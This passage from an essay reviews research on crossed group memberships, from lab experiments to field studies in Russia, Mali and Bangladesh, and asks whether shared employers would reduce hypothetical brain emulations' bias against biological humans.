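CC treats all divisions as equally important, which Selway acknowledges as a limitation. Suppose the divisions by employer and by original person both crossed the line between emulations and humans perfectly. If emulations cared a great deal about their clans but saw their jobs as just a way to pay for hardware, mixed clans would do much more for humans than mixed firms, and the scores would not reflect this difference.

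CC also doesn't account for how different the groups are, so its value is the same whether fast emulations run at twice human speed or a million times human speed. Each person must belong to exactly one group in a division, so CC can't represent an emulation that works for one firm and owns part of another. CC compares only two divisions at a time, so two scores of 0.5 could mean either that many different humans have ties to emulations or that the same few rich humans have all the ties.

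CC also leaves out how often a division matters, and emulations' speed makes this omission more serious. If a mixed firm had one serious dispute with a rival each year, its human members would be reminded every year that they and the emulations were on the same side. A typical emulation would experience a thousand years between disputes, while its quarrels with other emulations could come up every day.

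Selway suggests weighting each division by its importance. Researchers have tried to estimate such weights for human societies by surveying people or studying newspaper coverage. Nobody can survey emulations, but psychologists have run many experiments on how people treat someone who shares one of their groups but not another.

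## Laboratory experiments that cross two artificial or assigned groups

Most of the mechanisms that political theorists describe depend on what people would lose by fighting. Psychologists have looked for a simpler one, in which people think better of a member of another group, or even of that whole group, when they notice that the member also belongs to one of their own groups. If this happens, an emulation might become less biased against biological humans by working with a few of them, even if it could easily replace them.

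### How the experiments work

Crossed categorization is an experimental design that divides the same people into two groups in two different ways. An experimenter might tell people that they belong to either a Red or a Blue group, and also to either a Round or a Square group. Someone who is Red and Round shares both groups with other Red Rounds, one group with Red Squares and Blue Rounds, and neither with Blue Squares. The experimenter asks participants to rate members of each of the four combinations or divide money among them. A comparison group usually does the same task with only the Red and Blue labels.

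Deschamps and Doise (1978), in *Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations*, expected the second division to reduce bias along the first. Their reasoning starts from the way sorting things into categories distorts how people judge them. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, describes a 1963 experiment in which Henri Tajfel and a colleague asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each a little under a centimetre longer than the last. When the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, people judged the shortest B to be about two centimetres longer than the longest A, twice the real difference. Later experiments found that people also see members of one category as more alike than they are.

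A girl judging boys and girls will therefore tend to exaggerate how much they differ and how much girls resemble each other. If the children also form a Red and a Blue group, each with boys and girls, colour works against both errors. She now shares a colour with some boys, so boys seem less different from her, and some girls are in the other colour group, so girls seem less alike.

Two experiments by Deschamps and Doise fitted this reasoning. In one, teenage girls rated groups of people on stereotyped traits. Half rated "young people", "adults", "males" and "females", and the other half rated combinations such as "young females". The girls who rated combinations saw smaller differences both between the ages and between the sexes.

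In the other experiment, boys and girls sat around a rectangular table, with boys along two sides and girls along the other two. In one condition, the experimenter gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls next to them, gave blue pens to the rest, and said that there was now a group of Reds and a group of Blues. The children then played games and estimated how well everyone had done. Without the pens, each sex thought it had done better than the other, but this bias disappeared when the pens were used. Children even rated those of the other sex and the other colour as highly as those who shared both groups with them.

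If this result held generally, it would be good news for biological humans, because a firm that employed both humans and emulations would improve its emulations' opinion of all humans, including those who worked elsewhere or had no job.

### People who share neither group

Later experiments were less encouraging. Rupert Brown and John Turner suspected that pen colour and sex did not matter equally to the children, so they crossed two artificial divisions instead. In *The criss-cross categorization effect in intergroup discrimination* (1979), they randomly assigned 139 schoolchildren aged 12 and 13 to five conditions. One condition had a single division, and the children rated their own group and the other group. The other four had two divisions, and the children compared people who shared both their groups with people who shared only the first, people who shared only the second, people who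 shared neither, or everybody, depending on the condition.

The children were biased when there were two divisions, but not when there was one. Their bias was greatest when they compared people who shared both of their groups with people who shared neither, and it was not statistically significant when they rated everybody. With fewer than thirty children per condition, the differences between conditions are rather uncertain. The single division also produced no bias, unlike the one in Tajfel's Bristol study, so crossing it with a second division could not have reduced bias.

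Brown thinks the most definitive laboratory work on the question may be a set of 1991 studies by the Belgian psychologist Norbert Vanbeselaere, who used two divisions of equal importance. Bias against people who shared at least one group with the rater almost disappeared, as Deschamps and Doise would have predicted, but bias against people who shared neither seemed to grow.

Psychologists still disagree about how people judge someone who shares only one of their two groups. Brown accepts that other experimenters have generally not replicated Brown and Turner's finding of bias against such a person. Crisp and Farr (2004) read the literature differently in *Moderation of Intergroup Memory Bias via Crossed Categorization*, reporting that people usually rate such a person no better than they rate an outsider in an experiment with a single division. One possible reason is that people pay more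 attention to negative information than to positive, so the group they don't share affects their judgment more than the one they do.

The experiments agree much more that sharing neither group makes things worse. For an emulation in a mixed firm, the people who share neither group are the biological humans who work at other firms or have retired. In Hanson's scenario, nearly all biological humans would soon fit that description.

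### The additive pattern

In a 1994 summary of a research grant, Norman Miller counted six patterns that psychologists had found in how people treat those who share both, one or neither of their groups. In 1998 Miller and Lynn Urban tried to explain the differences among them with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Michael Migdal, Miles Hewstone and Brian Mullen published another meta-analysis the same year.

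*Effects of race and political identity on interpersonal cooperation* (Willcox, Imada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common result is the additive pattern, in which each shared membership raises a person's rating by a separate amount. People who share both groups with the rater are rated highest, people who share one are rated lower, and people who share neither are rated lowest. In another pattern, exclusivity, only people who share both groups get any benefit, and everyone else is treated as an outsider.

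To see how the additive pattern works, imagine an emulation that works at one of two firms, each of which employs half of all emulations and half of all biological humans. On a scale from 1 to 10, the emulation rates people as follows:

- 7 for an emulation at its own firm
- 5 for an emulation at the other firm
- 5 for a human at its own firm
- 3 for a human at the other firm

The average rating is 6 for emulations and 4 for humans, a gap of 2. Suppose the same emulation, without knowing anyone's employer, would also have rated emulations 6 and humans 4. Learning where people work then leaves the average gap unchanged, but raises the rating of human colleagues by one point and lowers the rating of humans at the other firm by one point.

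Whether crossing has reduced bias here depends on which people you compare. Emulations at the other firm and humans at the rater's own firm both get 5, so bias seems to have vanished. But the gap between emulations at the rater's firm and humans at the other firm is 4, so by that comparison bias seems to have doubled.

*Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations* (Mullen, Migdal and Hewstone, 2001) pooled experiments with one and two divisions. Crossing two divisions increased bias on some definitions and decreased it on others. According to the summary by Prati, Crisp and Rubini in *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*, bias was weaker than in experiments with one division when people shared one of the two groups, and stronger when they shared neither. Mullen's team also concluded that crossing "does not eliminate ingroup bias by any definition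 of the term".

Mullen and colleagues also found that people were more biased when their own group made up a smaller share of the total. If that carried over to emulations, the outnumbered biological humans would be more biased than the emulations, which is better than the reverse if emulations have most of the power. They also found that real groups did not produce more bias than artificial ones when two divisions crossed, although real groups do produce more in experiments with one division. This is some reason not to dismiss experiments with pens and shapes.

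### Mixed firms and firms with no humans

The additive pattern can also be used to compare mixed firms with firms that employ only emulations. In the table, which keeps the same invented ratings, everyone starts at 3 and gets 2 more points for being an emulation and 2 more for working at the rater's firm.

| Who works where | Average rating of emulations | Average rating of humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
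| One firm employs all emulations and no humans | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Four equal firms employ only emulations | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Two equal firms each employ half of the emulations and half of the humans | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Splitting the emulations among four firms narrows the gap between how they rate each other and how they rate humans from 4 to 2.5, but only because they rate each other lower. They still give humans a 3. The split might make emulations less likely to unite, but it does not make them less hostile to humans.

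Mixed firms raise the humans' average, but all of the gain goes to colleagues, and the average gain shrinks as the number of firms grows. With forty mixed firms instead of two, each emulation would have only a fortieth of the humans as colleagues and would give humans 3.05 on average. The two divisions would still cross perfectly, with a CC of 1, and the gap would still be 2.

An experiment with three groups gives slightly more reason for hope about internal divisions. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, put people into three artificial groups instead of the usual two and found no significant bias towards people's own group. Perhaps having only two groups suggests a contest between "us" and "them". But no two of these three groups shared a label that the third lacked, whereas factions of emulations would have something in common that biological humans lacked.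 A closer test would give two of the three groups a shared label.

### Does less sorting mean less bias?

Crisp and Farr argued that most experiments had not tested Deschamps and Doise's idea, because experimenters usually asked people to rate combinations, such as Blue Rounds. Deschamps and Doise had made the bolder prediction that the existence of Blue Rounds would make a Red Round think better of Blues in general.

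Crisp and Farr tested this on 42 women at university. They told each woman that she was better at estimating the number of red shapes on a slide than blue ones, which put her in a "red" group. Two thirds were told that they were also in a "circular" group, because they were supposedly better at estimating circles than four-sided shapes. Some women then wrote about what blue people in general were like, others about blue people who were also in the circular group, and the rest about blue people who were not.

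Next, the women read personality profiles of one red person and one blue person, each with six good and six bad traits, and later wrote down the traits they remembered. Crisp and Farr focused on the traits that flattered the women's own group, which were the red person's good traits and the blue person's bad ones. The average memory score for these traits was 1.87 among women who had only the red and blue groups to think about, 1.50 among those who had written about blue people in their own circular group, and 2.42 among those who had written about blue people who shared neither group. Memory for the other traits hardly differed.

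The profiles didn't mention circles or squares, so thinking about blue people who shared a group seems to have affected how the women remembered a blue person whose second group they didn't know. An emulation that thinks about its human colleagues might similarly become a little fairer to humans it has never met. But there were only 12 to 15 women in each condition, and the differences were less than one trait. The drop for the shared group was statistically significant, but the rise for women who shared neither group was not (p = 0.094).

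Vescio, Judd and Kwan (2004), in *The crossed-categorization hypothesis*, were more pessimistic. Deschamps and Doise had argued that crossing groups makes people sort others less strongly into groups, which then reduces bias. Hardly anyone had measured the strength of this sorting, and nobody had measured both it and bias in the same experiment.

Vescio, Judd and Kwan ran two experiments with crossed divisions. In one they crossed race (Asian or white) with sex, and in the other they crossed relationship status (single or in a relationship) with coming from a big or small town. In both, people sorted others into groups less strongly when two divisions crossed than when there was only one, but they were no less biased.

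Crossing the groups does change how people sort others, but this may do little to reduce bias. An emulation could stop thinking of its accountant mainly as a biological human and still rate human accountants two points lower than emulated ones. The result also fits the additive pattern, in which the average gap between two groups stays the same when a second division crosses the first.

### When generosity costs something

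Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, asked people to choose between keeping money and helping a partner. Unlike rating somebody highly, helping cost the participants money. The participants, students at an American public university, first rated six paintings and estimated the number of dots in six pictures. Whatever their answers, they were all told that their taste in art put them in Group A and their dot estimates put them in Group Y.

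Each student then imagined having 300 cents and decided how much to send to a partner, who would receive double the amount. The partner faced the same choice. If both sent everything, each would end up with 600 cents, but a student would earn more by keeping everything, whatever the partner did. The students played with four imaginary partners. The 367 students who remained after exclusions sent the following amounts on average.

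| Partner | Average amount sent, in cents |
|---|---|
| Shares both groups | 209 |
| Shares only the dot group | 181 |
| Shares only the art group | 170 |
| Shares neither group | 168 |

Imada and colleagues tested two theories. According to the first, people help members of their own group because they expect those members to return favours, so sharing one group should be enough and sharing a second should add nothing. The second, social identity theory, predicted the order they found, in which people gave the most help to partners who shared both groups with them.

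They call the effect additive, but the benefit of sharing both groups was larger than the sum of the benefits of sharing each one alone. Among partners from the other art group, those who shared the dot group got 13 cents more than those who didn't. Among partners from the same art group, the difference was 39 cents. Sharing only the art group made no significant difference. Compared with partners who shared neither group, those who shared both got 41 cents more, and those who shared one got, on average, only 8 cents more. Sharing one group therefore gave partners about a fifth of the benefit of sharing two, which is closer to exclusivity than the word "additive" suggests.

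If emulations behaved like these students, human colleagues would gain little from sharing an employer with them, because they would still differ in substrate. An additive pattern with equal weights would give a human colleague half of the extra generosity that an emulated colleague receives, but these results would give about a fifth. *Crossed-categorization, evaluation, and face recognition*, a 2010 experiment, hints at the same pattern. The effects of shared groups added up in people's ratings, but people were better at recognising faces only if they shared both groups with the person pictured.

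However, the students were fairly generous to everyone, giving more than half of the money even to partners who shared neither group with them. The differences between partners were also modest. The gap of 41 cents between the extremes was a little over half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary.

Students who felt more attached to their groups did not favour them more, but students did send more when they expected more from their partner. They expected 201 cents from a partner who shared both groups and 145 from one who shared neither. This suggests that biological humans could get better treatment from emulations by being reliable partners, whether or not emulations saw them as part of their own group. However, the students stated their expectations after deciding what to send, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

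The money was also imaginary, but *Shared Group Memberships Mitigate Intergroup Bias in Cooperation* (2023), by Uğurlar and colleagues, used real money. Its first experiment assigned each of 292 people to two artificial groups based on their favourite shape and colour. People cooperated most with partners who shared both groups, less with those who shared one and least with those who shared neither, so the order, at least, also holds with real money.

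### More than two divisions

Emulations' four divisions and the substrate boundary make five, but nearly all the experiments use two. Prati and colleagues report that people can handle about four divisions at once. Given more than four, people may stop using categories and judge the person as an individual. In several experiments, people were less biased against a member of another group when they knew five of that person's group memberships instead of one.

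The extra memberships reduced bias whether or not the rater shared them. In another experiment, people who listed several groups they belonged to became less biased than people who wrote about only one. This is one of the few results that favour divisions that exist only among emulations. An emulation that saw itself as an engineer, a member of its clan and a resident of a fast city might attach less importance to being an emulation, even if no biological human belonged to any of those groups.

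An emulation might also see all its groups as made up of much the same people. Prati and colleagues describe research on social identity complexity, which is how far people think of their own groups as having different members. People who think their groups largely overlap are less tolerant of outsiders. If every engineer, clan member and resident of the fast city that an emulation knew was also an emulation, belonging to more groups could give it more reasons to care about the division between emulations and biological humans.

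A drawback of judging people as individuals is that opinions of their group may not change. An emulation that gets to know a human engineer very well may decide that she is nothing like other humans, and become her friend without changing its opinion of the rest.

### Jobs in mixed teams

Experiments on teams are the closest laboratory match to a shared employer. Suppose a team of two Reds and two Blues has two jobs, planning and checking. If both Reds plan and both Blues check, jobs and colours are aligned (the experimenters say "convergent"). If each job goes to one Red and one Blue, jobs and colours cross. Everyone works together in both cases, so the only difference is who does which job.

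Marcus-Newhall, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Cross-cutting category membership with role assignment*, ran two experiments in which people's jobs on a team either cut across their groups or matched them. In the first, people whose jobs cut across groups thought their team members were more alike and showed less bias when dividing rewards. The researchers thought this happened because people did not dislike the task and had a chance to get to know each other. In the second experiment, they made the task less pleasant and gave people less chance to get to know each other, and it then made no difference whether jobs cut across groups.

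Sharing an employer with humans is therefore not enough to make emulations less biased. A firm could employ thousands of humans and emulations but give all the technical work to emulations and all the client meetings to humans. Even if both groups did the same jobs, the reduction in bias might depend on decent work and some ordinary conversation. Emulations that ran much faster than their human colleagues would have serious difficulty talking with them.

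Minorities usually favour their own group more than majorities do. In *Cooperative Interaction and Intergroup Bias*, Bettencourt and Dorr (1998) tested whether mixing jobs across groups could reduce this bias. In two studies, both minorities and majorities were less biased when jobs were mixed across the groups than when jobs matched group membership. In the second study, this held even though members of the two groups had not interacted beforehand. Mixed jobs made the groups less noticeable and changed how people identified with them, but only the change in identification helped explain the reduction in bias.

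In *Numerical representation and cross-cut role assignments*, Bettencourt, Molix and colleagues (2007) investigated why mixing groups across jobs can make a majority's attitudes worse. They suspected that an even mix within each job hides the fact that one group is larger. Members of the majority had more favourable attitudes when the researchers mixed jobs in a way that made the imbalance noticeable, and also when each group had its own job. But when the researchers gave each group its own job and made the majority's larger numbers less noticeable, the majority's attitudes got worse, as they had with evenly mixed jobs.

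These results are hard to reconcile with the 1998 studies. They concern the majority group, which matters most here because emulations would be the majority. They might be a reason to avoid equal quotas. In the invented population of 200 humans and 800 emulations, a team of two humans and eight emulations would reflect the balance in society, while a team with five of each would hide it. If every team had the same proportions as the population, the division between teams would also cross the division between humans and emulations perfectly.

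### Colleagues for an hour

The shared groups in these experiments are usually less than an hour old, and their other members are often strangers or fictitious. Such short experiments can't show whether having the same employer for twenty years would matter much more than having the same taste in paintings, or would matter less because people get so used to their colleagues that they stop noticing what they have in common.

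The experiments also leave out people like Gluckman's Nuer husbands, who had in-laws on the other side of a feud. Laboratory participants don't risk losing a relative, and they never have to choose between their two groups, because the groups never fight. If an emulation's clan decided to seize a mixed firm's buildings, the emulation would have to choose between its clan and its human colleagues. Its ratings of those colleagues when there was no conflict might poorly predict its choice.

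Most of the bias in these studies is also as mild as the bias in Bristol. Imada and colleagues cite many studies in which people gave more to members of their own group than to strangers whose group they didn't know, but gave members of the other group no less than they gave those strangers. Crossing the groups might change who receives such favours without changing anyone's willingness to do harm.

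Experimenters who use artificial groups usually try to make both divisions equally important. Even so, Imada's students gave more weight to the division based on dots than to the one based on paintings, although they felt closer to the group that shared their taste in art. Outside the laboratory, nobody balances the divisions beforehand, and an emulation might care far more about being an emulation than about where it works.

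## Experiments with real groups, where one division may outweigh the rest

When one division matters more to people than another, the results can be very different from the additive pattern. Grigoryan (2020), in *Crossed categorization outside the lab*, reports that Urban and Miller's meta-analysis treated the additive pattern as the baseline but found a lot of variation around it, mainly in experiments with real groups. This is probably because people care more about some of their real groups than about others. If emulations cared enough about substrate, they might ignore whether a biological human worked for their own firm. In that case, giving every firm the same mix of humans and emulations might not improve anyone's opinion of their human colleagues.

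### Six other patterns

Grigoryan lists six alternatives to the additive pattern. The table shows how an emulation would rate people from 1 to 10 under each one, knowing only their substrate and employer. The ratings are invented, and each row averages 5, so only the differences within a row are meaningful. In the two hierarchical patterns, substrate is the more important division.

| Pattern | Emulation, same firm | Emulation, other firm | Human, same firm | Human, other firm |
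|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Category dominance (substrate) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Category dominance (employer) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Inclusive | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Exclusive | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hierarchical acceptance | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hierarchical rejection | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Equivalence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In category dominance, people rate others by one division and ignore the other. If substrate dominates, an emulation thinks no better of a human it has worked with for twenty years than of a human stranger. If employer dominates, it rates human and emulated colleagues equally, and rates humans at other firms no lower than emulations there.

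In the inclusive pattern, the emulation fully accepts anyone who shares at least one membership with it. It accepts its human accountant as a colleague and emulations at rival firms as fellow emulations, so only humans who work elsewhere are outsiders. In the exclusive pattern, it fully accepts only those who share both memberships, and it treats the accountant and the rival emulations the same as human strangers.

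In hierarchical ordering, people consider the more important division first, and the result determines whether they consider the other one. In hierarchical acceptance, an emulation distinguishes between emulated colleagues and emulated rivals but doesn't care where a human works. In hierarchical rejection, it likes all emulations equally and distinguishes only among humans, preferring human colleagues to other humans. In equivalence, neither division matters.

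In three patterns (substrate dominance, exclusive acceptance and hierarchical acceptance), a human gains nothing from sharing an employer with the emulation. But the average gap between emulations and humans is 2 points in each, the same as in the additive pattern. A survey that measured only emulations' opinion of humans in general therefore could not show whether working together helped.

### Hong Kong and Bangladesh

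In an early study in Hong Kong, Marilynn Brewer and colleagues (1987) examined how schoolchildren felt about other children who differed from them in sex, ethnic group or both. Sex mattered more than ethnic group. Grigoryan cites the study as an example of both category dominance and hierarchical acceptance.

In Bangladesh, Miles Hewstone, Mir Rabiul Islam and Charles Judd (1993) crossed religion (Muslim or Hindu) with nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian), and religion outweighed nationality. Psychologists have since classified these results differently. Grigoryan cites them as an example of hierarchical rejection. Grigoryan, Cohrs and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Categorization and Intergroup Bias*, cite them as an example of category dominance, in a loose sense in which the weaker division keeps some influence.

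The difference between strict dominance and hierarchical rejection matters to someone like a Hindu citizen of Bangladesh. If religion strictly dominates, Muslim fellow citizens think no better of her than of a Hindu from India. Under hierarchical rejection, they think somewhat better of her because she shares their citizenship. A biological human in a firm that also employs emulations would be in much the same position.

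Grigoryan and colleagues also cite the Bangladesh research for a third result, in which people who shared one group with the rater were rated as badly as people who shared neither, because the group they didn't share seemed threatening. The 1998 meta-analysis by Migdal, Hewstone and Mullen found no general support for this effect. However, the researchers in these experiments judged how threatening the groups were afterwards instead of measuring it.

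Psychologists have often concluded that whichever division produced the most bias was the most important, and then explained the bias by that importance. This reasoning is circular, so they can't use it to predict which division will produce the most bias.

### Eight divisions in Russia

Grigoryan measured importance separately and crossed many more divisions than usual. Eight experts helped choose the divisions that mattered most in Russia: ethnicity, religion, gender, age, education, fluency in Russian, job skill and immigration status. The 524 participants came from six ethnic groups, and each read descriptions of ten people. One described Svetlana, a 25-year-old Russian Muslim who was born in Russia, spoke fluent Russian and worked as a skilled professional without a degree. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they liked each person and how much they would want that person as a neighbour.

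Religion caused the most bias. With other characteristics held equal, sharing a participant's religion raised a person's rating by 0.78 points. Sharing ethnicity raised it by 0.74 points, and sharing an age group or job skill level raised it by 0.30 each. The other four shared memberships had no clear effect.

Grigoryan tested for category dominance by separating ratings of people who shared the participant's religion from ratings of people who didn't. In both sets, ratings rose by 0.54 points with each additional shared membership. If religion had dominated, the other memberships would have made no difference. Splitting the ratings by religion and ethnicity together gave much the same result. Grigoryan concluded that the additive pattern held and that none of the alternatives did. Only two ratings were of someone who shared all eight memberships with the participant, too few to test the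 exclusive pattern directly, but ratings rose steadily up to seven shared memberships.

This is encouraging for biological humans, because it means a very strong division need not cancel the effect of weaker ones. But some of the steady rise probably reflects status. About 90 per cent of the participants were professionals, and slightly more had a higher education. Participants of every background preferred educated, skilled people who spoke good Russian. So people who had more in common with a typical participant also tended to have higher status. When Grigoryan took the characteristics of both people into account, the gain from each shared membership fell from 0.55 points to 0.37. The figures of 0.54 do not appear to include this correction.

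A steady rise in the total also doesn't mean that every shared membership helps. Sharing a gender added only 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Emulations might likewise think better of people who had more in common with them, even if sharing an employer made no difference.

The preference for high status suggests a problem with speed as common ground, since Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status. If emulations treated speed as these participants treated job skill, slow emulations would mostly admire fast ones. Being slow would do little to make even slow emulations like biological humans, since sharing a low rank doesn't automatically make two groups like each other.

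Participants also ranked the eight memberships by how important each was to their identity. On average they put education and occupation first and religion last, although religion caused the most bias. Those who ranked religion highly rated people of other religions lower than other participants did, but rated people of their own religion about the same. So if emulations said their work mattered most to them and their substrate hardly at all, this would be only weak evidence that they would treat human colleagues as equals.

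### When the weaker divisions cannot make up the difference

Grigoryan and colleagues used a similar method with 1,281 people in Australia, Armenia, Brazil and India. Again each participant rated ten people, this time on a scale from 1 to 6. Eight divisions were the same in all four countries: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, place of residence, education, occupation and income. Local experts helped choose a ninth for each country, which was fluency in English in Australia, sexual orientation in Armenia, political views in Brazil and caste in India.

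People favoured others of their own religion in all four countries, by 0.14 to 0.20 points. Ethnicity caused clear bias in Armenia and India, but not in Australia or Brazil. Age, place of residence and education caused no clear bias towards people's own group in any country. The largest effect by far was for sexual orientation in Armenia, at 0.72 points. In Brazil, people favoured those who shared their political views by 0.27 points, more than they favoured those who shared their religion.

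The researchers did not test which pattern the ratings followed, but their averages show how one division can outweigh several others that still have some effect. In Armenia, sharing a participant's religion raised a stranger's average rating by 0.17 points, sharing their ethnicity by 0.17 and sharing their gender by 0.08. These total 0.42, well below the 0.72 for sharing their sexual orientation. If the effects add up, an average participant would have preferred a stranger who shared only their sexual orientation to one who shared only their religion, ethnicity and gender.

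In the additive row of the table above, being an emulation adds 2 points (*s*) and working at the rater's firm adds another 2 (*e*). If *e* is above zero, the rater rates a human colleague above other humans. But it prefers her to an emulation at a rival firm only if *e* is larger than *s*.

If *e* and *s* are both 2, the choice is a tie. Suppose a dispute over a tax on computing hardware then makes everybody think about substrate, and *s* rises to 4. The human colleague still gets 5 points, but the emulation at the rival firm gets 7. Working together counts for as much as before, but the emulation now sides with the other emulation. If the dispute also makes the emulation stop caring about its employer, *e* falls to zero and substrate dominates.

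A shared employer therefore protects humans only to the extent that it still matters to emulations when they are thinking about substrate. The same is true of a copy clan's tie to a living human original. The clan might be very loyal to her in ordinary times, but a survey taken then would not show how its members would treat her during a conflict between emulations and humans.

The experiments in Russia and the other four countries may make shared memberships look more useful than they would be in such a conflict. Each description listed all of a person's memberships together, so participants were unlikely to overlook the ones they shared. An emulation campaigning against human landlords would have a strong reason to mention only that the landlords were human.

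### Importance, threat and conflict

Grigoryan and colleagues also tested three explanations for why some people were more biased than others. The first was identification, or how important a group membership was to a person's sense of who they were. The second was symbolic threat, the belief that another group's values are incompatible with those of one's own. The third was perceived conflict, which they measured by asking participants how much conflict there was in their country between groups such as rich and poor people.

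They then tested all three together in 46 comparisons between particular groups, such as how professionals rated unemployed people. Symbolic threat predicted bias in 19 comparisons, always in the expected direction. Identification predicted it in 10, and in nine of those, people who identified more strongly were more biased. Perceived conflict predicted bias in only four, and in two of those, people who saw more conflict were *less* biased. With 46 tests, two or three would probably be significant by chance, so the evidence for perceived conflict is very weak.

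Identification predicted bias mostly when members of a higher-status group rated a lower-status one. Symbolic threat, the perception that another group has incompatible values, predicted bias mostly against minorities, including rich ones. Biological humans would be a small, rich minority in Hanson's scenario, so if this pattern carried over, an emulation that thought humans had incompatible values would probably rate them lower. Shared work might help if it convinced emulations that their human colleagues wanted much the same things.

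These are correlations, though. People may have decided that a group's values were incompatible with theirs because they already disliked the group. If so, changing their minds about its values might not make them like it more.

Oddly, rich participants who saw more conflict between income groups were less biased against poor people, perhaps because they were more aware of inequality and of their own advantages. An emulation might likewise recognise a conflict with biological humans and think the humans had the better case.

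Comparing whole divisions gives a different result from comparing individuals. In all four countries, participants rated education and income as very important to their identity, but these divisions caused little or no bias towards their own group. Religion was less important to them but caused more bias, and they saw more conflict and threat between religions. The researchers suggest that people use their jobs and incomes to judge how well they are doing, and that bias develops around groups people think of as fixed, such as religions and ethnic groups. An emulation's substrate and the person it was copied from would usually both be fixed, while its employer could change, but this does not settle which division would matter most to emulations. A division can also become fixed in practice, as it might for Hanson's lifelong teams.

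### Joking cousins in Mali

We can learn little about politics from ratings of imaginary people. In *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2009) tested a tie that people in Mali use every day. Mali had many ethnic groups, but its parties did not follow ethnic lines, and ethnicity did not predict well how people voted. One possible reason was *cousinage*, or joking kinship, an old system of alliances between families with particular surnames. For example, a Keita and a Coulibaly may exchange standard jokes even when they meet for the first time. The Keita belong to the Malinké ethnic group and the Coulibaly to the Bambara, so their alliance crosses the ethnic division. Other joking cousins belong to the same ethnic group.

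Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, described the design before the main results were in, which makes it harder to suspect the researchers of choosing their hypotheses to fit the data. The researchers filmed two actors giving the same typical campaign speech. They then went door to door in the capital, Bamako, and showed people one of the videos on a portable player with headphones, varying the surname they gave for the politician.

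In Mali, a surname reveals a person's ethnic group and who their joking cousins are. Depending on the surname they heard, viewers could tell that the politician was from their own ethnic group or another, and in either case whether he was their joking cousin. One further set of viewers heard no surname, and another heard their own. Everyone then answered questions about the speech and the politician, including whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

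Viewers found a politician's promises more credible if he came from their own ethnic group or if he was a joking cousin. Dunning and Harrison concluded that neither tie became the dominant basis for voting, because each cut across the other. A politician from another ethnic group could therefore gain trust through a tie unrelated to ethnicity. Such trust is closer than a higher rating in a laboratory to what biological humans would need from sharing an employer with emulations, since believing a promise can be the start of an alliance.

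The researchers' difficulties in setting up the experiment also show that such a tie works only if people recognise it. In early trials, viewers correctly guessed the politician's ethnic group from his surname three quarters of the time, though they had more than 14 groups to choose from. They were worse at recognising joking cousins, partly because Malians disagree about some of the alliances. Dunning and Harrison therefore limited the main experiment to alliances that nearly everyone knew. Similarly, if an emulation didn't know that a human worked for the same firm, or didn't think of a distant branch as "us", sharing an employer could not make it trust the human's promises.

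In Mali, strangers also maintain the tie by joking with each other in everyday life. Most emulations would run too fast to joke like this with human colleagues, so a mixed firm would need another way to remind both groups of what they have in common.

The experiment is limited because the researchers took whoever was willing to participate, and women were underrepresented. They also ran it in a country where ethnicity already mattered little at elections. Joking kinship may be one reason for that, but a tie that works when few people vote by ethnic group might fail when nearly everyone does. Similarly, a mixed firm might not stay important to emulations once politics divided them from biological humans.

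Joking kinship did not prevent the violent conflict that began in Mali in 2012, which *Fear Not For Man?*, by Calvo, Lavallée and colleagues, describes. This does not refute the experiment, which was about how people judged candidates, and the ties might have made the conflict less severe. But a tie that makes a politician more believable may be too weak to stop an armed group.

### Which ties politicians have reason to use

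The same two groups can be allies in one country and rivals in another. Dunning recounts research by the political scientist Daniel Posner on the Chewa and the Tumbuka, who live on both sides of the Malawi-Zambia border. Colonial administrators drew the border without regard to who lived where, and the cultural differences between the two peoples are much the same on each side. Yet Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi were more likely than those in Zambia to object to marrying each other and to voting for each other's candidates.

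Posner's explanation is that the Chewas and Tumbukas are each large compared with Malawi's population, so politicians there can build support by appealing to one group or the other. In Zambia, a much larger country, neither group can provide much support on its own, so politicians appeal to both as people from the Eastern region, and the shared region comes to matter more than the ethnic difference. The two countries differ in other ways, although Posner found evidence against explanations based on electoral rules and missionaries.

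If this is right, a shared membership can gain or lose importance without any change in who belongs to it. Emulations and biological humans in the same city might come to see each other as fellow citizens if neither could win an election without the other. If emulations could easily win alone, their politicians would have less reason to mention the city.

Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, surveyed 2,700 citizens of Kyrgyzstan in two rounds, starting a few months after serious violence between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in 2010. They combined ordinary survey questions with experiments, and concluded that crossing divisions alone do not produce cooperation. They argue that people's responses to political leaders who offer an alliance also depend on whether the ties created by crossing divisions are mutual and at what level the divisions cross.

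A copy clan's tie to its human original, for example, might not be mutual. If a living woman had ten thousand copies, each copy might think of her as the one human in the family, while she could not know more than a few of them. The copies might expect her to side with them in a dispute with other humans, and she might not. Or she might count on them and find that they barely remembered her.

Divisions can also cross at one level but not at another. For example, a firm might employ both humans and emulations but keep them in separate departments. A leader who asked the emulated staff to stand by their human colleagues would be appealing to many who had never worked with a human.

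## Country data: civil wars and riots

How people rate a stranger, or whether they believe a politician, is only indirect evidence about violence. Political scientists have also compared violence across countries and districts. Countries whose divisions cross have had fewer civil wars, but in Indonesia, riots between Muslims and Christians killed more people in places where religious and income divisions crossed.

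### Civil wars

In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), Selway tested whether CC helped predict civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He used public opinion surveys to calculate how far religion cuts across ethnicity in each country. In Sri Lanka, for example, the two divisions are nearly aligned, because most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu. The government fought a civil war against Tamil separatists there from 1983 to 2009.

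The scores helped only in combination with a country's ethnic diversity. If nearly everyone belongs to the same ethnic group, it hardly matters whether religion cuts across ethnicity.

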